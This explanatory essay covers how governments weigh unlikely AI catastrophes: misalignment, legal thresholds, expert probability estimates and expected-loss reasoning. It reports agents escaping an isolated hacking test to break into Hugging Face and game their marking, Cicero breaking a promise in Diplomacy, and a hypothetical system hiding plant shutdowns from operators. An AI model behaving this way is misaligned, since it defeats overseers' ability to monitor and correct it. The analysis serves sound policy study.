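# Political leadership and unlikely AI catastrophes

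## What counts as an unlikely AI catastrophe

An unlikely AI catastrophe is a national or global disaster that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause, but that many of the people who study it think improbable. Terrorists might use an AI system to design a pathogen, or an army might give an AI system control of its missiles. The most contested possibility is that AI systems cause a catastrophe nobody intends by pursuing goals their makers did not give them. Presidents, prime ministers and legislators have to decide how much attention to give this possibility against known problems such as wars, recessions and hospital queues.

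The question reached governments quickly. In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) recounts that on 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, which had a hundred million users within two months. Three computer scientists had earlier shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks behind such systems. Two of them, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, later endorsed a public statement about society-wide risks from AI. Kolt lists the third, Yann LeCun, among the prominent researchers who play those risks down. A head of government therefore cannot settle the matter by asking the most decorated experts, because they disagree.

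### Misalignment and loss of control

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals, or behaves in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. In Kolt's example, engineers give an AI system the seemingly harmless job of reducing the energy that water treatment plants use. A plant uses the least energy when it has no power, so the system cuts the power. The system has done exactly what the engineers asked, but they left out the condition that the water must stay clean.

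Better instructions would not remove the whole problem. Kolt also describes a system that learns to save energy by selectively shutting plants down in situations that the human operators fail to notice. The goal the system has come to pursue differs from the written one, and an inspector who looks only at the hours under observation will find nothing wrong. None of this requires malice or consciousness. Kolt compares it to a company whose owners measure success by profit alone and whose managers then make money in ways that harm everyone else.

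The engineers have not lost control in either version. Once somebody notices the foul water, an operator can restore the power and switch the system off. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The waterworks case would become one if the system changed the operators' passwords, or copied itself to computers they did not know about, so that nobody could switch it off and stop it from saving energy. Loss of control can also occur without misalignment. For example, a saboteur could release a self-copying program that follows his instructions faithfully but that nobody, including him, can stop.

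A catastrophe is harm on a national or global scale. If one town's water fails for a day, that is an accident, but if a single system runs an entire country's water supply and fails everywhere at once, that is a catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss, such as people losing for good any say over their own future. The survivors of a plague that kills tens of millions can rebuild, hold inquiries and change the law, but extinction leaves nobody to do so. People often conflate the two kinds of catastrophe in public debate, although they call for different evidence. A minister may find it quite plausible that a misaligned system could wreck a power grid, but far-fetched that this could lead to extinction.

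### Black swans and grey swans

Statisticians draw the possible outcomes of an uncertain event as a curve, with common outcomes under the hump and extreme ones in the thin tail. A tail risk is an outcome at the far end of the tail, unlikely but very harmful. Calling something a tail risk suggests that somebody has at least a rough curve. Nassim Taleb, a writer on uncertainty and finance, popularised the term "black swan" for events that lay outside everyone's curve. The term refers to European ornithologists' belief that all swans were white, which they held until they came across black ones in Australia.

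Kolt quotes in full Taleb's three criteria for a black swan. The event is an outlier, because "nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility". It has an extreme impact. Afterwards, people concoct explanations that make it look predictable.

A misalignment catastrophe would meet the second criterion by definition, and it could easily meet the third, since a commission of inquiry might assemble the earlier warnings into a neat story. The first criterion is harder to meet because it requires an event outside normal expectation. Researchers have publicly predicted this kind of disaster for years, and it already has its own literature, conference workshops and statutes. Kolt also cites several surveys in which AI researchers expressed concern about catastrophic harm.

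Kolt nonetheless calls such events "algorithmic black swans", defining the term more loosely as consequential events that are hard to predict but easy to explain in hindsight. His category extends beyond misalignment to crop failures from automated farming, drug-discovery software repurposed for chemical weapons, and damage to democratic institutions. His examples from outside AI include the 2008 recession and the COVID-19 pandemic, though he notes in a footnote that Taleb objected to calling the pandemic a black swan. The objection is understandable, since influenza had killed millions in 1918 and health ministries had plans for another influenza pandemic.

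The better argument for Kolt's label is that the details of a catastrophe are hard to predict. AI developers are often surprised by what their own systems can do. Kolt cites a model that failed completely at logic and mathematics questions, then answered them almost perfectly after longer training alone. He also cites Cicero, a Meta program that learned to play the strategy game Diplomacy and promised another player it would not attack a territory, then attacked it. Developers see only the abilities they test for, so they can miss dangerous ones. As Kolt acknowledges, other researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are. A model's size also sometimes predicts its performance fairly well. Still, a person can foresee that some advanced system will one day escape correction without knowing which system, when or how.

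Writers on risk call this middle case a grey swan, meaning an event that people have foreseen but not prepared for. The term fits a misalignment catastrophe better than Taleb's "black swan" does, at least for anyone who finds the warnings credible. A thorough sceptic would say that nothing in the past *convincingly* points to such an event, whatever people have predicted, and that plenty of well-publicised disasters never came. On that view the event is either impossible or a true black swan, and the warnings could be right only by chance. The choice of term therefore depends partly on how much weight one gives the evidence. It also has political consequences, because a president whose advisers had reports warning of a catastrophe is more likely to be blamed for it than one who could not have foreseen it.

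Kolt's own recommendations suit grey swans, events that people can partly imagine. He argues that companies have too little reason to prevent large-scale harm, since most of the harm would fall on others, and he asks regulators to practise "algorithmic preparedness". Regulators should aim to anticipate large-scale harm, use a varied portfolio of rules that can grow with the technology, keep trying new rules, and give more weight to the worst outcomes when they compare costs and benefits. This is sensible advice for grey swans, but for an event that nobody has imagined, a regulator can build only general defences, such as spare capacity and fast communication.

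### Risk and deep uncertainty

A European roulette wheel has 37 pockets, so a bet on a single number wins once in 37 spins on average. Nobody knows where the ball will land, but the casino's owner can use the odds to budget for a bad night. Economists call this risk in the narrow sense, meaning that the outcome is unknown but the probabilities are known.

The odds of an earthquake are rougher estimates. Seismologists have catalogues of past earthquakes and a working theory of how strain builds up along a fault. They cannot predict the day an earthquake will happen, and they disagree about the very largest ones because so few are on record. But they can give a city a usable probability for the next thirty years, and engineers can base a building code on it.

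An AI system of a kind nobody has built before has no fixed set of outcomes to count and no earlier cases to study. Researchers even disagree about the mechanism of a catastrophe, such as whether greater capability makes hidden goals more likely or whether ordinary testing would expose them in time. This is deep uncertainty, which means that decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the causal model. Not everything about AI is this uncertain. A developer can run a model through a task ten thousand times and count how often it disobeys, but nobody has a trustworthy way to get from that count to the chance of a national disaster.

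Experts publish probabilities for such a disaster, but these are based on judgement rather than on a record of how often such disasters happen. Some philosophers and statisticians argue that every probability is a degree of belief, so roulette and AI differ only in how firmly one should hold the number. Whether or not they are right, a leader who consults a different expert may well get a different probability for an AI catastrophe, while the odds at roulette will stay the same.

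### Where the law draws the line

Legislators who want to impose duties on companies need a threshold, and California's chose one in Senate Bill 53, enacted on 29 September 2025. It applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. In the text that an archive of AI legislation has published as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on such a model will contribute materially to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

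- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commits, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

California's definition therefore covers loss of control. The legislature also named it in the bill's opening findings, alongside hacking and biological attacks, and made it a reportable event in its own right. If a loss of control causes death or bodily injury, the developer must inform the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

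New York first used a different term, "critical harm". The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, defined it as "the death or serious injury of one hundred or more people" or at least $1 billion in damages, according to the online commentary *RTFB the RAISE Act*. Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that replaced this term with California's "catastrophic risk", effective 1 January 2027, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison of the two statutes by the law firm Cooley. The old definition dealt with weapons of mass destruction and autonomous conduct by a model. The new one, in the bill printed as the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), expressly lists evasion of control. Cooley notes that the amendment also removed the original act's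 ban on deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which leaves duties of disclosure and reporting.

Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress had not passed a statute to override state laws as of 29 November 2026, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reviewed the attempts to do so.

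The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", which it defines without a threshold of deaths or dollars. The online edition AI Act Documents gives the definition as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 51 classifies models as posing systemic risk based on their capabilities, and officials presume that a model qualifies once the computation used to train it passes a set amount. Loss of control is not in the definition but appears in a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law. The recital's list of dangers, as given in AI Act Documents, includes models making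 copies of themselves, interference with critical infrastructure, and a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. Kolt had complained that European regulators neglected general-purpose systems and large-scale harm, but he was working from the 2021 draft, and the enacted text partly addresses his complaint.

These legal definitions are a poor guide to what a head of government should fear most. A bad train crash can kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, which is far below harm on a national scale, let alone extinction. The American thresholds make more sense as triggers that require a company to assess and report a danger well before it could threaten a country. The definitions also leave out true black swans, because they cover only "foreseeable" risks, and a slow loss of control through many small failures that each injure fewer than fifty people, because they require a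 "single incident". California and New York both exempt risk from lawful activity of the federal government, so neither statute would cover a catastrophe that began in a lawful military programme, even though the president would have to deal with it immediately.

### What a leader has to decide

A prime minister who understands these terms must still answer three questions. How likely is the event, given that the published estimates rest on judgement and the experts disagree? How much should its size count when weighing a remote chance of losing a country against the near certainty of a bad winter in the hospitals? And what should the government do before anyone is certain, when it may act too late if it waits, or pay for protection against a danger that never existed if it acts early? Answering the first question does not settle the other two. A leader who thinks the event very improbable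 may still buy the cheap precautions, while one who thinks it fairly likely may doubt that a government can do anything to help.

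## How likely a misalignment catastrophe is, and how far the estimates can be trusted

Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from a small fraction of 1% to about one half. Much of the gap exists because the estimates cover different outcomes, such as human extinction or a million deaths, and different periods, with some ending in 2030 and others having no deadline. Most also include every way AI could cause a disaster, including its use by a terrorist, so misalignment accounts for only part of the estimated risk. A leader who is given an estimate of 10% therefore needs to know which outcome and period it covers and who made it.

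### What researchers and forecasters say

One much-quoted figure comes from AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks them how likely it is that progress in AI will wipe out humanity or leave it with a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" (question reproduced in Kauk, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to a Hungarian article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group emailed 19,874 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed those it had invited by mistake. Their median answer was 10% and their mean 18.3%. The median had been 5% a year earlier.

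The answers varied widely around the median. In the 2023 round, Kauk reports, the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 70%. The question also has no deadline, so one person may have estimated the risk over the next twenty years and another over the next thousand. Nine in ten of the researchers contacted did not reply, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the researcher who leads the survey argues that people underrate its methods because of misunderstandings.

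Wording can greatly affect the answers in such surveys. The same researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked the similar-sounding question of when every occupation could be automated, the answer was 2098. The extinction figure looks steadier, since Portfolio reports a mean of 18.2% across three versions of the question.

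Someone can give this outcome a 10% chance and still worry more about other risks. Only 46% of the respondents thought a powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83% for AI that makes false information easier to spread. Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words.

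Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked about misalignment separately in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which makes their study more useful here. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The study involved 272 experts from 37 countries and ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 AI risks, the experts who knew the subject divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or similarly large damage to something like democracy or privacy.

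On average, the panel gave misalignment about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as before, and 9% if they took pragmatic and cost-effective precautions. The estimates for a related category, "dangerous capabilities", were 21.5% and 12%. That category covers abilities such as deception and hacking, whether a criminal exploits them or a misaligned system uses them unprompted, so it overlaps with misalignment and the two sets of estimates can't simply be added together.

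These numbers are startling for a five-year period, but there are good reasons to discount them. A single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion, so an expert could expect a "catastrophe" in this sense without expecting mass death. Most of the experts work on AI risk, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than the wider profession and less accurate than practised forecasters. The panel also gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with precautions. If the risks were independent, that would imply about a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the figures this way because the risks are probably correlated. Still, the panel may have given no estimate below 5% because it found it hard to think in small probabilities.

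Forecasters who track their accuracy give much lower numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly questions a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events such as elections and wars. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. That threshold is about 800 million deaths, compared with one million in the Delphi study. According to Insider.gr's Greek report on a Bloomberg analysis, the median expert put the chance at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The median superforecaster put it at 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%.

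Those answers depend heavily on how fast AI improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert puts the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work by then. The panel thinks smaller disasters are likely, with the median expert giving a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Fifty deaths is close to California's legal threshold for a catastrophic risk. Most of the panel expects something of that size, but very few expect a tenth of humanity to die.

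The institute had run a more ambitious exercise in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and published the results in 2023. AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, the medians were 12% among experts and 2.13% among superforecasters. The 2026 panel gave 5% and 2.4%. The participants were not the same, so the fall among experts may reflect who took part. The superforecasters' figure barely changed, despite four years of rapid progress in AI.

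### Ten per cent, according to people in the industry

The 10% figure that made headlines in September 2026 came from individuals. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned that month and accused his employer and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly supported him. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. Many retellings changed this to "about 10%".

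International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate" and that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI laboratories. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, gave no number, but Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible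 loss of control "in the very near term".

Palisade's interviewees know the systems well, and some of them have seen models that the public has not. But they are not a representative sample of any group. Palisade found them through its own contacts, and it admits that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. They may also have a commercial motive. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, one of the interviewees, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her salary.

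### Yearly odds

Governments plan in years and terms of office, so it helps to convert the estimates to yearly probabilities. If the chance of an event over *n* years is *P*, and each year carries the same risk, the chance in any one year is 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*). For 10% over ten years, this gives 1 − 0.9^0.1, which is 0.0105, or about 1 in 95. Dividing 10% by ten gives nearly the same answer, but this shortcut becomes less accurate as the probability rises. The tournament superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 works out to a yearly chance of about 1 in 20,000.

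| Estimate | Event | Period | Total chance | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi panel, no new precautions (Saeri and colleagues) | misalignment causes over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or similar | 5 years | 17% | 1 in 27 |
| Delphi panel, pragmatic precautions | the same | 5 years | 9% | 1 in 54 |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | human extinction from AI | 10 years | over 10% | over 1 in 95 |
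| 2026 panel, AI experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity | to 2100 | 5% | 1 in 1,500 |
| 2026 panel, superforecasters | the same | to 2100 | 2.4% | 1 in 3,100 |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | human extinction from AI | to 2100 | 3% | 1 in 2,600 |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | the same | to 2100 | 0.38% | 1 in 20,000 |

The AI Impacts figure is missing because a probability without a deadline can't be converted to a yearly one. Small changes to a deadline also matter. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article changed "within the next decade" to "this decade", which would more than double Hubinger's yearly odds.

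The assumption of equal risk each year is convenient but almost certainly wrong, because the AI systems companies build in 2040 will probably be more dangerous than the chatbots of 2022. If the superforecasters' entire 0.38% risk fell within a single decade, the chance in each of those ten years would be about 1 in 2,600, and a president in office then would face a much larger risk than the average across all years.

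"Low probability" is a fair label for the superforecasters' estimate of extinction, which is 1 in 20,000 a year, or about 1 in 5,000 over a four-year presidential term. Hubinger's estimate is too high for that label, since it implies a chance of at least 1 in 95 a year, or 1 in 24 over the same term. A yearly chance of 1 in 95 is about that of a hundred-year flood, which American banks require homeowners to insure against. The Delphi panel's figure is higher still, though for a smaller disaster. Under nearly all of these estimates, a catastrophe is less likely than not, and many people seem to mean only that when they call it unlikely.

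Calling a risk "low" can suggest that it is tolerable, but people also differ in how much risk they will accept. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of former officials and retired officers in which a majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey.

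### The argument that the numbers are worthless

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by pointing to a record of good judgement. They believe all three fail for extinction from AI.

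Induction needs a reference class, a set of similar past events. A car insurer, for example, looks at accidents among drivers of the same age in the same city. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and large industrial accidents. We can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it, the two things most in doubt.

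Deduction can work without past cases. No one has watched an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Physicists can then use data from nuclear tests to work out how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. AI has no comparable accepted theory. The best-known candidate is that a system able to improve its own design would produce better and better successors in a runaway process. The mathematician Klainerman (2026) rejects it in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*. He grants that AI systems can already improve some of the algorithms used to train them. He compares this to biology, where chemists can make many of the components of a cell but have never got them to sustain one another as a living thing. If he is right, some routes to extinction are ruled out.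 His argument applies less to a system that runs a country's power grid badly and resists correction, since it would not need to redesign itself.

Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, puts the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but warns that averages mislead when each input could be wrong by orders of magnitude. Suppose a modeller thinks there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 30%. The average is about 3%, which the modeller does not believe is the true risk. A minister who receives only the average misses the most important part of the model, which is that the risk is probably 0.1% but could be 30%.

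The remaining reason to trust an estimate is the forecaster's record. Superforecasters have earned trust on elections and wars, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this skill carries over to such a different kind of event. They add a mathematical objection. Imagine two forecasters who predict a great many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always states the true probability. The second does the same but never goes below 1%, so she overestimates the risk of a one-in-a-million disaster by a factor of ten thousand. How long would it take for this error to show in her record?

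Her floor, ε, is 0.01 here. The two forecasters differ on only a fraction ε of events. Under the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the second forecaster loses an amount of order ε on each of those events, or order ε² on average across all events. Luck gives the scores a variance of about 0.1. An observer can detect the difference only when the number of forecasts, *N*, is large enough that √(0.1/*N*) is well below ε². This requires *N* of order 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million. Under the Brier rule, which uses squared errors, the average loss is of order ε³ and the observer needs about a trillion forecasts. No forecaster will ever make that many predictions, so an observer may never detect a habit of exaggerating rare disasters.

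Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to something that then happens, which encourages forecasters to err on the high side for unlikely events. Once somebody has published a median estimate, later forecasters may start from it and adjust only a little.

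There is some evidence for that last worry, at least for language models, the type of system behind chatbots. In November 2026, Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 of them. Their median answer was exactly 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among researchers. 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers probably repeat published human opinion. A civil servant who asks a chatbot for a second opinion on the 10% may therefore not get an independent one.

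### Replies to the argument

Much of this is convincing. A government should not treat 10% as a measurement or close an industry because of a survey. But Narayanan and Kapoor also want ministers to disregard the numbers altogether and reject policies that restrict AI development, and those positions are harder to justify.

If ministers decline to spend anything on preparing for loss of control, they are acting as though the chance were too small to justify the cost, even if nobody has written down a figure. Not knowing the probability is no reason to assume it is low. The story of the two forecasters shows that an estimate of 1% might be ten thousand times too high without anyone being able to tell, but not that it is too high. The lack of reference classes and theories is equally compatible with a true figure of 20%.

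Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof falls more heavily on those who want restrictions, because the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a strong argument against banning open AI models or halting development, but a much weaker one against paying a laboratory to test models or writing an emergency plan, which hardly limit anyone's freedom. It is also an argument about political legitimacy, and it leaves open how likely a catastrophe is.

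Ministers may not need a precise figure. Suppose an emergency plan is worthwhile if the yearly risk exceeds 1 in 50,000, and a halt to development only if it exceeds 1 in 50. Every estimate in the table is high enough to justify the plan, but only the Delphi panel's figure without precautions justifies the halt. These thresholds are invented, and the estimates in the table cover different events, but the example shows that forecasts differing a thousandfold can still be enough to settle one decision but not another.

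Hickman (2024), a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in a reply titled *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that assigning probabilities even to rare or unique events is useful for policy. He says probabilities make people accountable, because others can check who has predicted AI progress well, and that they complement scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor agree about forecasts of progress, as long as the questions are clear. The dispute is over how far a good record on near-term events is evidence that a forecaster's extinction estimates can be trusted. It is surely some evidence. If AI causes an accident that kills fifty people in 2028 and one group of forecasters had thought this nearly impossible, a prime minister would have reason to trust that group's other AI forecasts less.

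*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different way to produce the estimates. It argues that the problem begins before anyone assigns a probability, because nobody can list all the catastrophes that AI might cause. Analysts tend to infer future disasters from past ones and overlook other kinds. Under the proposal, one team would write detailed stories of possible catastrophes, including their causes and what might have stopped them. Insurance underwriters, working independently, would then estimate how likely and how costly each catastrophe would be, and officials would combine the results and repeat the exercise. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. A federal programme has asked them to estimate their losses from a bomb that scatters radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta.

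This does not fully answer the objection, because the underwriters would still be guessing at the probabilities. But officials can dispute one step in a story, such as whether a rogue system could pay for its own computers, and see how far the estimate moves, which they cannot do with a median.

### What the agent incidents of 2026 show

Arguments about misalignment relied on thought experiments and small laboratory demonstrations until July 2026, when a real case occurred. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, in what it believed was an isolated environment. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Insider.gr, the OpenAI researchers running the test did not know this was happening.

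OpenAI later invited two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to SMARTmania's summary of their findings, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim was to learn how the test was marked so that they could game it. Other AI developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

This was misalignment in the plain sense. OpenAI wanted to know how well its agents could hack, but the agents pursued a good mark instead, as the system in Kolt's waterworks example pursued low energy use instead of a working water supply. The incident also shows that misaligned behaviour can spread across hundreds of agents and reach an outside company before the people in charge notice. Because the behaviour started in a test, it casts doubt on the idea that ordinary testing would keep such behaviour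 safely in the laboratory.

The incident is weaker evidence of loss of control. For a time, OpenAI's researchers had lost control in practice, because they could not correct what they did not know about. But the company later found out, published what had happened and brought in investigators. No one has reported that the agents resisted being switched off. They were also taking a hacking test, so OpenAI had asked them to break into computers, but they chose the wrong ones. An agent that had spent months answering customers' emails and then attacked a company would be more alarming. A single incident also can't show how often this happens, because the public does not know how many comparable tests ended without one.

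A catastrophe would require much more than has happened so far. GZERO Media, a political-risk outlet, expects rogue AI systems and people who misuse AI to cause crises, and it wants regulation, but it distinguishes events that cause panic or even deaths from the end of civilisation. Extinction would require even more. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a process that destroyed the world's institutions would still need another mechanism to kill every survivor. The Hugging Face agents did not show that they could do this or that they were aiming to. Some readers go further and see the incident as only a security lapse that ordinary fixes would cure.

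By Bayes' rule, how much the incident should change a leader's estimate depends on how much more likely such an incident is if a catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Suppose a minister started at 1%, and thinks an escape like this was 90% likely in a world heading for catastrophe and 60% likely in a world that will avoid one. The evidence multiplies her odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises her estimate to about 1.5%. If she had thought such escapes only 9% likely in the safer world, her estimate would rise to about 9%. The incident should most affect the estimates of people who had been confident that AI systems would stay within the limits of their tests. A sceptic who always expected escapes, but also expected engineers to contain them, can reasonably keep the same estimate.

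The large surveys all ended too early to show how experts reacted to the news. AI Impacts gathered its answers in 2024, the Delphi panel finished in November 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute closed its questions on 10 June 2026, about a month before the agents reached Hugging Face. Some of the institute's forecasters had written that warning events would push governments to adopt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The low figures therefore depend partly on governments responding to warnings, and they become less reliable if a leader uses them as a reason to do nothing.

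## The argument from expected loss

Expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. The annual chance of a house fire is about 1 in 300, according to the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a lecture by the government minister Andrew Leigh. If a fire would destroy a house worth $600,000, the owner's expected loss is $2,000 a year, and an alarm that halves the risk is worth up to $1,000 a year. People who want governments to prepare for an AI catastrophe often apply the same reasoning to a whole country. Their argument has four premises:

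1. A catastrophe caused by misaligned AI would do enormous harm.
2. Its probability is not negligible.
3. Some measures would lower that probability.
4. A government should pay for a measure when the expected loss it avoids exceeds its cost.

Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would kill all 340 million people in the United States, and that each life is worth $10 million. The loss would be $3.4 quadrillion. A measure that cut the probability by 1 in 10,000 would be worth $340 billion, and one that cut it by 1 in a million would still be worth $3.4 billion.

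In this calculation, lowering a risk from 10% to 9.99% is worth as much as lowering one from 0.01% to zero, because both cut the probability by 1 in 10,000. The starting probability matters only because it limits how far the risk can be reduced. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in a million, even a perfect defence is worth no more than $3.4 billion.

The result also depends on how many people would die, as these illustrative figures show:

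| Deaths | Loss at $10 million per life | Value of cutting the risk by 1 in 10,000 | Value of cutting it by 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $500 million | $50,000 | $500 |
| 1 million | $10 trillion | $1 billion | $10 million |
| 340 million | $3.4 quadrillion | $340 billion | $3.4 billion |

California's legal threshold is close to the first row, and the Delphi panel's definition of a catastrophe is close to the second. An official who multiplied the panel's 17% by the loss in the bottom row would exaggerate the expected loss several hundred times over, because the probability and the loss belong to different events.

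### The value of a statistical life

The $10 million figure is based on what people pay for small improvements in their own safety, not on anyone's opinion of what a person is worth. Economists estimate this by asking people directly, or by looking at how much people spend on bicycle helmets and smoke alarms and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.8 million in 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million, according to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*.

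Multiplying this figure by a whole population is controversial. The result, $3.4 quadrillion, is more than a hundred times what the American economy produces in a year, so Americans could never pay it. The price people put on small risks also doesn't measure what they would pay to avoid certain death, since most would give everything they had.

This objection only partly applies to the worked example. Removing a 1 in 10,000 risk from everybody is worth $1,000 a person, the kind of trade economists have observed. The $3.4 quadrillion is only an intermediate step in the calculation. The objection is stronger when the cut in risk is large. At the same rate, removing a 1% risk is worth $100,000 a person, more than the average American's share of a year's output. People who paid that much would soon be poor enough to value their remaining money above a little extra safety.

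Another problem is that the calculation ignores the difference between extinction and many separate deaths. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 340 million people equals 34,000 deaths on average, so it counts the same as 34,000 separate fatal accidents. One voter may think the risk of extinction is far worse than the accidents, since extinction would leave nobody to mourn the dead or bring up their children. Another may prefer the risk, because it will almost certainly kill nobody. Data on bicycle helmet purchases can't settle this disagreement, because someone who buys a helmet expects the rest of the world to carry on whether or not it works.

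### Published estimates of what prevention is worth

Richard Posner, an American federal judge, applied cost-benefit analysis to such disasters in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. According to Parson's (2007) review, *The Big One*, Posner examined asteroid impacts, climate change, bioterrorism and a runaway reaction in a particle accelerator, and argued that all four deserved more attention than they were getting. In a talk reported by the libertarian magazine *Reason*, he calculated that a plague that killed 100 million Americans would cost $700 trillion at $7 million per life, and added $300 trillion for pain and suffering, for a total of $1 quadrillion. The federal government was then spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack. By this arithmetic, the research would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of the plague by 1 in 500,000.

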